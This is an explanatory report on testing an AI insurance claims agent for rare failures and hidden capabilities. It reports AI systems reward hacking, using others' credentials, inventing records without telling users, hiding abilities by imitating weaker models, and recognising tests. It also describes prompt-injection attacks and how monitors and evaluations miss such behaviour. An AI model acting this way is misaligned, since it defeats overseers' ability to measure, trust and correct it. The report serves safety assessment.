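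Searches for past failures do miss some. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared two ways of finding cheating in agents' runs. One picked out runs with high scores, and the other used a language model as a monitor. Both methods found the same two cases. The monitor also found two that the search by score missed, and the search by score found one that the monitor missed. METR concluded that its count might be a significant underestimate. It also found that deciding what counts as cheating could be surprisingly hard, for instance when an agent wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers to a coding contest to use.

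### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The rule of three treats all clean tests alike, which wastes information. One attachment might never cause the insurer's agent to make a payment, while another would succeed once in 300 attempts, yet both can look clean after a single try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method that uses this difference in elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour.

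The tester first measures the elicitation probability p for each query in a small set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating from the probabilities the model assigns to words. The tester then takes the ten highest values and converts each into a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. The tester can extend this line to estimate p for the most dangerous query in 100,000 from a test of only 1,000.

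Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions, so they could compare forecasts from a small sample with the results from a large one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did.

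The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, which is more than those percentages suggest, so some must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. That difference matters more than the averages, because a developer who underestimates a danger may release the model.

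In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as "act as a health assistant", and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

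The insurer could apply the method to hidden instructions by writing 1,000 attachments, running the agent on each several hundred times with a dummy payment system, and examining the ten that came closest to succeeding. This would take hundreds of thousands of runs, although the team could stop early on attachments that show no sign of working. It would give a figure for the register's empty likelihood cell, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way. Even with that wide margin, the figure would be better than choosing between a 1 and a 4 by temperament.

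Jones and colleagues studied deployments up to a thousand times larger than their samples and drew the queries for both from the same source. They did not study what happens when the deployment queries come from a different source.

### When the future stops resembling the tests

All of these calculations assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Strigini pointed out that the RAND argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it will change. Inferring future risk only from past experience is an old mistake, sometimes called the Lucretius problem, and more data of the same kind does not correct it.

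If most of the agent's 40 wrong summaries came from handwritten forms, a storm that brings in thousands of handwritten claims will push the error rate above 5%, but the team can see this happening and measure again. It is harder to notice that a model acts differently when it recognises a test. If it does, even testing it on a faithful copy of last month's claims may not show how it will behave next month.

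A model update replaces the system that produced the record of failures. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. On tasks where it could cheat only by causing significant harm, its rate of cheating then rose from 28% to 78%. A developer would not deliberately train a model to cheat, so the size of the jump is no guide to ordinary updates. But it does show that training on one kind of task can change behaviour on another, where nobody may think to check. Models from a single family can also differ widely without being trained to cheat. In Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon.

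Even a repair can invalidate a record. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They thought operation could restore confidence only if the repaired program ran for a long time. If the developer updates its model every few months, the insurer may never accumulate many clean claims on the current version.

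A new tool makes possible failures that the record could not have contained. For improper payments, n was zero until the insurer connected the agent to the payment system, and the rule of three gives no bound when n is zero. Access to email has a similar effect because it lets strangers send the agent text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how agents that process emails and documents become exposed to hidden instructions, an attack they call indirect prompt injection. NIST says the risk is growing as companies give agents more work with outside data.

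An adversary breaks the assumption most thoroughly, because he looks for the cases the tests left out. Unlike ordinary claimants, a fraudster chooses his claims according to what the agent gets wrong. Suppose an attack on the agent works in 0.3% of attempts, the same rate that 1,000 clean tests allow. If the attempts are independent, a fraudster who can try 230 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice he learns from each refusal, so his chances are probably better.

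Competitions give some idea of what determined attackers achieve. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, so the rate also depends on who is trying. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks create a false sense of security, and reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models, which means a fraudster can practise on someone else's agent before approaching the insurer.

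Developers report their models' resistance to attacks in different ways. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic reported how often attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, whereas OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. An insurer that expects fraudsters to keep trying learns more from the figure for 100 attempts, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's score.

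### How incident databases select what they record

A company with a short record of its own can look at other people's failures. The AI Incident Database is the best-known collection. Contributors submit news reports, volunteer editors review them, and the database groups reports about the same event, according to Rao and colleagues, who compared its incidents with developers' lists of risks. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports.

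For a failure to reach the database, someone has to notice it, connect it with AI and tell a journalist, and then a contributor has to submit the story. An insurer that pays a fraudulent claim because of a hidden instruction might never notice. Even if it did, both the insurer and the fraudster would have good reasons to keep quiet. Failures that are visible, sudden and easy to describe are more likely to reach the database. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that harms to society as a whole reach the news less often because they develop slowly and are hard to trace. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 4% of the incidents but 18% of the risks that researchers list.

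The gap runs the other way for malicious use, which accounts for over 22% of recorded incidents but 17% of researchers' risks and only 4% of developers'. Rao and colleagues conclude that experts have a blind spot. That may be right, particularly about developers, but the press may be over-reporting malicious use, because a deepfake scam makes a better news story than a badly summarised claim. Rao and colleagues themselves treat researchers' greater attention to socioeconomic harm as foresight, not error. It is difficult to tell from news reports alone whether experts are overlooking malicious use or the press is over-reporting it.

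The database also doesn't record how much agents are used, so the insurer can't calculate a failure rate from it. Ten cases of agents making improper payments could be out of ten thousand payments or ten billion. A rise in the number of incidents could come from worse systems, wider use or more press coverage. Road safety has much better records, yet Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included.

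The insurer can still use the database to find kinds of failure it had not considered. One real case is enough to show that a failure can happen, however the case came to light. The absence of cases, whether in the database or in the insurer's own log, is much weaker evidence that a failure can't happen. Claimants who are paid too little will complain, but most who are paid too much won't, so the log will mostly show underpayments even if the agent makes both mistakes equally often. To correct for this, the team has to check a random sample of all payments.

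## What tests can and cannot prove about a capability

The insurer can learn what its agent has done by checking a random sample of payments. The harder entries in the register concern what the agent could do, such as splitting a payment to avoid a manager's approval. Before testers can look for an ability that nobody has seen, they need to know what would count as the agent having it.

### Having an ability without showing it

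A pianist asleep on a train can still play the piano, in the sense that she would play if she sat down at one and tried. Philosophers have analysed abilities with conditionals like this since the early twentieth century, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to AI. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it "trying" to. They leave open whether a model can try in the human sense, but count it as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is an attempt at X.

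Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model that fails when asked bluntly may therefore still have the ability, if a better prompt brings it out. Success has to be reliable because a model can also get answers right by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It would occasionally print a correct answer, but nobody would say it knew anything. The model also has to be trying, because one that has been told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding.

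Testers can check whether a model is trying to do X by changing the input. If it is, the output should change when they alter something that matters to X and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't. Suppose the insurer's agent settles a $12,000 claim with three payments of $4,000. It may be avoiding the $5,000 approval limit, or it may be paying separately for a repair, a hire car and a medical bill that each cost $4,000. The testers raise the limit to $15,000 and run the claim again. If the agent was avoiding the limit, it should now make one payment, and if it was paying item by item, it should still make three. Changing the claimant's name should make no difference in either case. Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same output in all circumstances, and that for some abilities almost any change to the input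 matters.

The definition also separates having an ability from displaying it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction, calling the knowledge a system has its competence and what it does when called on to use that knowledge its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with babies, who drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Psychologists then tested babies with puppet shows, which they could watch without needing any skill with their hands. Some objects in the shows rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones. The babies apparently expected objects to fall, and may have dropped their toys because they couldn't control their hands well.

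*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, which makes "unobserved capability" almost a contradiction in terms. This suits the paper's purpose of finding measured weaknesses that new training data could fix. It is less useful to the insurer, because the agent would seem to gain the ability to split payments only when someone wrote a test for it. Even under this definition, one failed item doesn't show that a capability is missing, since the question may have been ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the answer.

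### Why a success proves more than a failure

Testers can show that the agent is able to split payments by finding one set of conditions in which it does. Showing that it can't would require ruling out every set of conditions, and there is always another prompt or tool to try.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. When it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they drew out its best performance. In one case Barnett and Thiergart cite, a new harness raised a model's success rate at exploiting a type of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

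How much a success proves depends on the claim being tested. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. One split payment disproves the first claim and supports the second. Supporting the third would take repeated successes over a stated range of insurance claims. The insurer may not need that much evidence, because even an occasional split payment gets around its approval rule. Harding and Sharadin likewise hold that the required reliability depends on the capability, and accept that a single instance of some harmful behaviours may be cause for concern.

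Failures are still evidence, even though they aren't proof. Suppose the team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent can split payments, and that its testers would discover the ability 80% of the time if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the testers would find the ability only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the probability that it exists to only 44%. Barnett and Thiergart object, in effect, that nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

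Testers can make a failure more informative by removing other explanations for it. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak English even when they grow up around people. They might have the capacity for language but the wrong vocal tract for English. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, it was safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity. Similarly, the insurer learns more from a failed test if the agent had the payments manual and a working payment tool.

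In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to state what they are taking for granted when they treat a failed test as reassuring. For an existing model, they list three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test could not do the real thing.
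- The evaluators have adequately drawn out the model's abilities.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. The insurer might test whether the agent can write a program that divides a large payment, see it fail, and conclude that it can't split payments. But the agent can split a payment without a program by submitting the ordinary payment form three times.

Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. Two repeat the concerns about test tasks and elicitation, but apply them to precursors, the lesser abilities that evaluators hope will appear before a dangerous one. Evaluators must also have thought of the threats that the next models could pose. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability, and must appear early enough, as training computation grows, for someone to notice them. Evaluators also need to track everything that makes models more capable and forecast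 accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions rigorously, including the assumption that precursors will appear early enough.

They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They also want development of high-risk systems to stop where the justification is inadequate. That would probably stop a good deal of work immediately, given what they say developers can justify today. The disclosure requirement would be useful even to people who reject the other proposals. The insurer could ask its supplier for the first three assumptions, and even a refusal would be informative.

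### When the tester misses a distinction

The usual explanation for a missed capability is that testers didn't do enough to draw it out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, looks at the evaluator instead. An evaluator, whether a person or a program, can't grade a difference it can't perceive.

In Mahran's theory, each agent has a partition, which sorts inputs into groups. The agent can tell two inputs apart only if they are in different groups. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

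Mahran's worked example has twenty inputs, but four are enough to show the idea. The insurer could have four test claims, one for each combination of amount ($300 or $800) and invoice (genuine or forged). Its checking program reads only the amount, so it sorts the claims into two groups. The program sends a claim to a model, and the model passes if it returns any claim that the program can't distinguish from the original. Mahran calls this an echo test. The table shows how three models might reply.

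| Claim sent | Model that sees amounts and forgeries | Model that sees only amounts | Model that reads every amount as $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, $300 | Genuine, $300 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (pass) |
| Forged, $300 | Genuine, $300 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (pass) |
| Genuine, $800 | Genuine, $800 (pass) | Genuine, $800 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (fail) |
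| Forged, $800 | Genuine, $800 (pass) | Genuine, $800 (pass) | Genuine, $300 (fail) |

The first model can recognise forgeries but answers as if it couldn't. Its replies are the same as the second model's, so the insurer can't tell from the test which of the two it has. The third model can't pass the test because it can't tell the four claims apart. It gives the same reply to all of them, and the test requires two different replies.

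In the general proof, P_A(s) is what the evaluator perceives of an input s, and P_B(s) is what the model perceives. If the model draws every distinction the evaluator draws, then P_B(s) determines P_A(s), so there is a function h such that P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). Any system whose replies depend only on what the evaluator perceives has replies of the form E(P_A(s)). These equal E(h(P_B(s))), which depends only on what the model perceives, so the model could give the same replies. Conversely, if two inputs look the same to the model, it must answer them alike, and it will get at least one wrong whenever no single answer is acceptable for both.

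A pass therefore shows that the model is at least as discerning as the evaluator, but not how much more discerning it may be. Better prompts don't change this unless they disturb the imitation, but a more discerning evaluator can certify more. If the checking program also read the invoices, a model could pass only by showing that it can tell genuine invoices from forged ones. The first model would fail if it kept giving the replies in the table, but so would the second, and the insurer still couldn't tell a hidden ability from a missing one. Failure shouldn't be treated as a sign of hiding either, since the only model that fails in the table misreads amounts and hides nothing.

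The theorem is about discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If the agent can't distinguish an attachment that contains a hidden instruction from one that doesn't, it can't obey the instruction in one case and behave normally in the other. But an agent that can distinguish them may still be unable to carry out the instruction. For example, a program that copies its input passes every echo test but may be unable to answer a question about insurance.

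Mahran also makes stricter assumptions than real testing allows, namely that the model carries no memory from one test to the next and that it distinguishes two inputs either completely or not at all. To be sure of catching a weaker model, the evaluator has to try every input, which is infeasible for ordinary text. A model that confuses two inputs but replies partly at random can pass on both by luck, with a probability of up to one quarter if the evaluator tries each input once.

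Mahran proves that a more capable model could give the misleading replies, but not that any model would, or that it could work out what they are. To imitate a weaker system, it would need to know how that system behaves. The insurer therefore cannot use the theorem to estimate the probability that its agent is hiding something. The theorem does limit what a developer can claim, because a safety argument based only on behaviour depends on the assumption that the model is cooperating. The theorem does not cover tests that retrain the model, because retraining produces a different model.

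### When testing can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception to their rule about upper bounds, which is when the risk comes from people misusing a model. Testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. If they are better at this than any likely attacker, their failure is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. They may have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without refusals or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think such a bound is possible in principle, but that current evaluations very probably don't establish one.

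Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* bounds what human attackers can do by comparing their labour and skill with the testers'. In its example, a test team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and is probably more skilled. The insurer can make the same comparison on a smaller scale. Two employees working for a week could not match an organised fraud ring, but ten experienced testers who can read the agent's instructions might. The bound holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, so testers have to repeat the work as methods improve.

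It is harder to put an upper limit on what a model might do when no attacker is involved, because an ordinary input could bring out something the testers never saw. Redwood Research describes two ways to argue for such a limit, one of which starts with the developer listing the reasons a model might underperform in a test, such as reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating people. Training a version that helps with any request should remove the reasons that affect many tasks, and the developer then has to argue that the rest are unlikely. The argument also relies on the claim that models at the time were not capable enough to underperform selectively on purpose. Developers need to check that claim again for every new model.

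The other argument relies on fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of the dangerous task. The developer trains the model on some tasks and measures its performance on others. This works if any underperformance in the test would also have appeared during training, and if training removes it. The first condition can fail. If the developer uses five tasks for training and five for testing, the model might underperform on only one of the test tasks, and training would never correct it. Training may also fail to bring out an ability when people can neither demonstrate the task nor recognise good work. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and allows for a safety margin where the estimate is imprecise.

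The two positions overlap. Barnett and Thiergart say that a model's failure on a test shows little by itself, and Redwood Research sets out what else a developer would have to show. They differ more on whether any developer can show it. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the claim that testers have found everything a model could do when acting on its own, while Redwood Research thinks a developer could sometimes make that case, depending on the model and the task.

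Another approach is to set thresholds on the probability of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, classifies tasks by a model's chance of solving them within a fixed computing budget. It treats a task as out of reach if that chance is close to zero, and as reliably solvable if it is above a second threshold. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning.

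The insurer can choose its own threshold and apply the rule of three. If 3,000 attempts to make the agent split a payment all fail, the insurer can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 0.1%.

Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task. If the agent refused in 2,900 of the 3,000 runs, it tried only 100 times, and the upper bound on its success rate when it tries is 3%. The insurer can use the 0.1% figure as an upper bound on how often these prompts would lead to a split payment, but the 3% figure is more relevant if someone finds a way around the refusals.

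### Whether a claim about an unobserved capability can be refuted

The objection that "unobserved capability" is unfalsifiable has some force, because someone who believes a system has a capability can always say that a test missed it because too little effort went into the test.

The objection is right about claims that don't specify conditions. One example of the agent splitting payments would prove that it can do so under some conditions, but no finite number of tests without an example could prove that it can't do so under any conditions.

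Either claim becomes testable once the team specifies a task, a budget and an elicitation method. For example:

- **Task:** pay all of a $12,000 claim without a manager's approval when the approval limit is $5,000.
- **Budget:** 3,000 attempts, with up to ten minutes of computing time for each.
- **Elicitation method:** testers can read the agent's instructions and write any claim documents they like. They use the agent's normal harness with a dummy payment system, and they can't retrain the model.

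The team can now test the claim that the agent will make the payment at least once in every 1,000 attempts on average. If all 3,000 attempts fail, the team can use the rule of three to reject that claim with 95% confidence. If even one succeeds, the team knows the agent can make the payment.

Someone who still thinks the agent is dangerous has to say what the test left out. If they suggest 30,000 attempts, the team can run them, but if they suggest retraining the model, the team can reply that claimants have no access to the weights. Harding and Sharadin make a similar allowance for abilities specific to one deployment. Testers vary the conditions that users can change and hold the rest fixed.

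Some worries can't be turned into a test because nobody has thought of the task yet. Barnett and Thiergart count this among the fundamental limits of evaluation, and an insurer has no basis for estimating how likely such worries are to come true.

For tasks the team can name, whether it tried hard enough depends on whether its budget matches what a fraudster would spend. The team's own fraud cases provide some evidence of how much that is. Few people would spend six months learning to extract a single $12,000 payment, but more might if the same method worked on every claim.

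## Why a capability can go unseen in testing

Suppose the insurer's team makes its 3,000 attempts at a split payment and all fail. That result depends on the testers' prompts, the software they ran the agent in, the model version they had that month and their scoring rules. Researchers have measured the effect of varying all of these, and it can be large enough to make a failing system competent.

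### Prompts and later techniques

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that each take several steps. The model got 17.7% right when simply asked for the answer. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the same model wrote out its working first and got 78.7% right. With the nonsense word "Abrakadabra" in the same place, accuracy was 15.5%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

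Developers have since trained models to write out their working without being asked, so this sentence matters much less now. But a tester in 2021 with good problems and honest scoring would have badly underestimated the model and could not have known which sentence was missing.

Prompting is only one of the techniques that people apply to a model after its initial training. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, surveyed many of them, including tools, harnesses, further training on chosen examples, and methods that generate several answers and pick the best. They compared these techniques by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Suppose a tool raises a model's score on a benchmark from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with five times as much computation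 also scores 55% without the tool. On this measure, the tool is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation.

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than 20. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each factor applies only to the benchmark on which the researchers measured it. A calculator, for example, can improve a model's arithmetic but not its letters to claimants. The survey is three years old, but its subject has become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A negative test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

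### The harness

A model's test score can depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with two harnesses on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that humans can solve in every case. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (the material a model has in view) during a long task. Both results came out on the same day.

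The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because its standard harness doesn't favour any developer. That is the right figure for ranking models. The 99.9% is more informative for assessing what the model could do, because it shows that most of the failures under the standard harness did not come from a fixed limit in the model.

The insurer's supplier might add better memory to its harness in a routine update and describe it as a convenience for claims handlers. An agent that used to lose track of a claim after twenty steps could then follow it to the last payment. The risk team would have no reason to repeat its tests unless someone told it that a change to the harness counts as a change to the system.

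### Scoring, and tasks that are too easy

METR summarises what an agent can do as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

The same runs can yield several success rates if the agent sometimes cheats. Suppose the insurer gives its agent 100 difficult claims. The agent handles 50 properly, fails 30, and gets the other 20 marked as correct by exploiting a mistake in the checking program. Its success rate is 50% if the team counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts cheating as success, and 62.5% if it discards those 20 runs. None of these figures clearly measures the agent's capability. The agent might have been able to handle the 20 claims without cheating, and the 50% figure doesn't account for that. Cheating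 is also a skill the insurer would want to know about, and only someone who reads the runs will see it.

Tasks can also be too easy to show the most an agent can do. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could estimate only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". An agent that completes nearly everything in a test may be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. If the insurer's hardest test claim needs three payments, the test can't show whether the agent could coordinate 30 payments across ten claims.

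### Published studies of older models

A company that can't run its own tests may rely on published ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how current those are. They found 18,574 papers, published from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested named language models on applied work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They then compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the testing took place. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

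The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap arose partly because some papers tested an old model and others tested a cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family was already available.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The gap may be smaller for these papers because the estimated dates for the others are too late, or because researchers who record their dates also use newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor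 did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many published conclusions would change with a better model.

Their findings on missing details matter at least as much to a risk team. Of the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. A paper that omits this could be describing a model in roughly the same condition as Kojima's before the extra sentence was added. Yet 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and someone who reads only the abstract has no basis for discounting them.

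Small shortfalls in testing also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that a test falls short of best practice in nine respects, including the model, the tools and the prompt. If each shortfall leaves 95% of the system's performance intact, 63% remains after all nine (0.95⁹). If each leaves 90%, 39% remains. The calculation treats the nine shortfalls as independent, which they concede is a simplification, since extra computing time can make up for a poor harness. But it shows how researchers can make a reasonable choice at every step and still measure about half of what the system can do.

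### Tests that end too early

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends going beyond this. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. In practice, a model's propensity can hide its capabilities, because an agent that declines the first request never gets far enough for a tester to see what it can do.

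Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic notes a model can handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Kumari describes the company's proposed alternative test in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A second model plays the user and responds to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

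Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran 176 harmful scenarios on agents built from several leading models. Tests over several turns consistently found more harmful behaviour than tests with a single prompt, and for some models they found about twice as much. Because only some models showed this doubling, an insurer shouldn't double every single-prompt result.

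Some increase in failures would come simply from having more messages. If the insurer's agent had a 1% chance of mishandling each message, and the messages were independent, about 10% of ten-message exchanges would contain at least one mistake. Claimants routinely write ten messages about a claim, so a single-message test doesn't reflect how the insurer actually uses the agent.

Grading can also go wrong. Developers often use one model to judge another's replies, because people can't read them all. Kumari gives Anthropic's example of a judge that passes a reply containing harmful information because the reply also includes a warning. Ryan adds that even the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question can change the results.

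Besides fixed sets of questions, OpenAI tests models with AI auditors that alter a task after seeing how the model responds and then try again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. These findings are evidence that the models can behave this way, but not that they tend to in ordinary use.

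Testers sometimes leave out the most informative conditions for good reasons. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan. Until such tests resume, the company will learn less about abilities that depend on that access. Similarly, the insurer avoids losing money by testing with a dummy payment system, but it can't discover how the agent would respond to a quirk of the real one.

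### An experiment with abilities that researchers had hidden

In all these cases, nobody knew the system's full capability, so nobody could tell how much of it the better test had still missed. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose full capability they already knew.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A test without the password would therefore miss what the models could do. The researchers then tried to recover the missing performance through further training without the password. They knew what full recovery would look like because they could measure how well each model did with the password.

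Training on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully. So few examples could hardly have taught a model to write programs or solve mathematics problems, so the training must mostly have released an ability the model already had. Training on one task also tended to release abilities in others, even when the researchers had locked those abilities with a different password. This suggests that testers don't need to guess exactly which ability is missing.

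The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, when the researchers could only score the model's own attempts and reward the better ones. This often recovered the ability, but not always. Rewards can't strengthen a behaviour the model never produces, and a model that imitates a weak model may rarely produce a good answer.

A member of the insurer's team could demonstrate a split payment in five minutes. If the supplier were willing to train a copy of the model on twenty such examples and the copy still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than 3,000 failed prompts. The supplier couldn't run this test for a method of deceiving the bank's fraud checks that no human fraudster has found, because nobody could demonstrate it.

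Greenblatt and colleagues used fairly small models and chose how to hide the abilities. An ability that became hidden in some other way, during the training of a much larger model, might be harder to recover. They showed that training can recover hidden abilities when prompting fails, and that its success depends on the examples available. Their experiment did not measure how often models outside the laboratory have hidden abilities.

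### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting the cases where that reasoning mentions a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tracked that count through part of a training run and found that it rose from 2% to 20.6%. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, which discusses the results, quotes an explanation that the run was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and came before any safety training. Developers can't assume that models learn to recognise tests only from safety exercises, because training meant to make o3 more capable had the same effect.

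In a later study, OpenAI widened the question from tests to metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or supervised. Metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during capabilities training. The increase appeared in tests of ability and in games as well as in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

Reported signs of evaluation awareness fell between some 2026 models and rose between others. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found mentions of alignment testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Later in the year, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Longterm Wiki, a secondary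 source, reports that Apollo found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

Percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because some tests are more obviously artificial than others. The percentages also include only cases where a model writes that it recognises a test. The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised as many but mentioned it less often. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without mentioning them.

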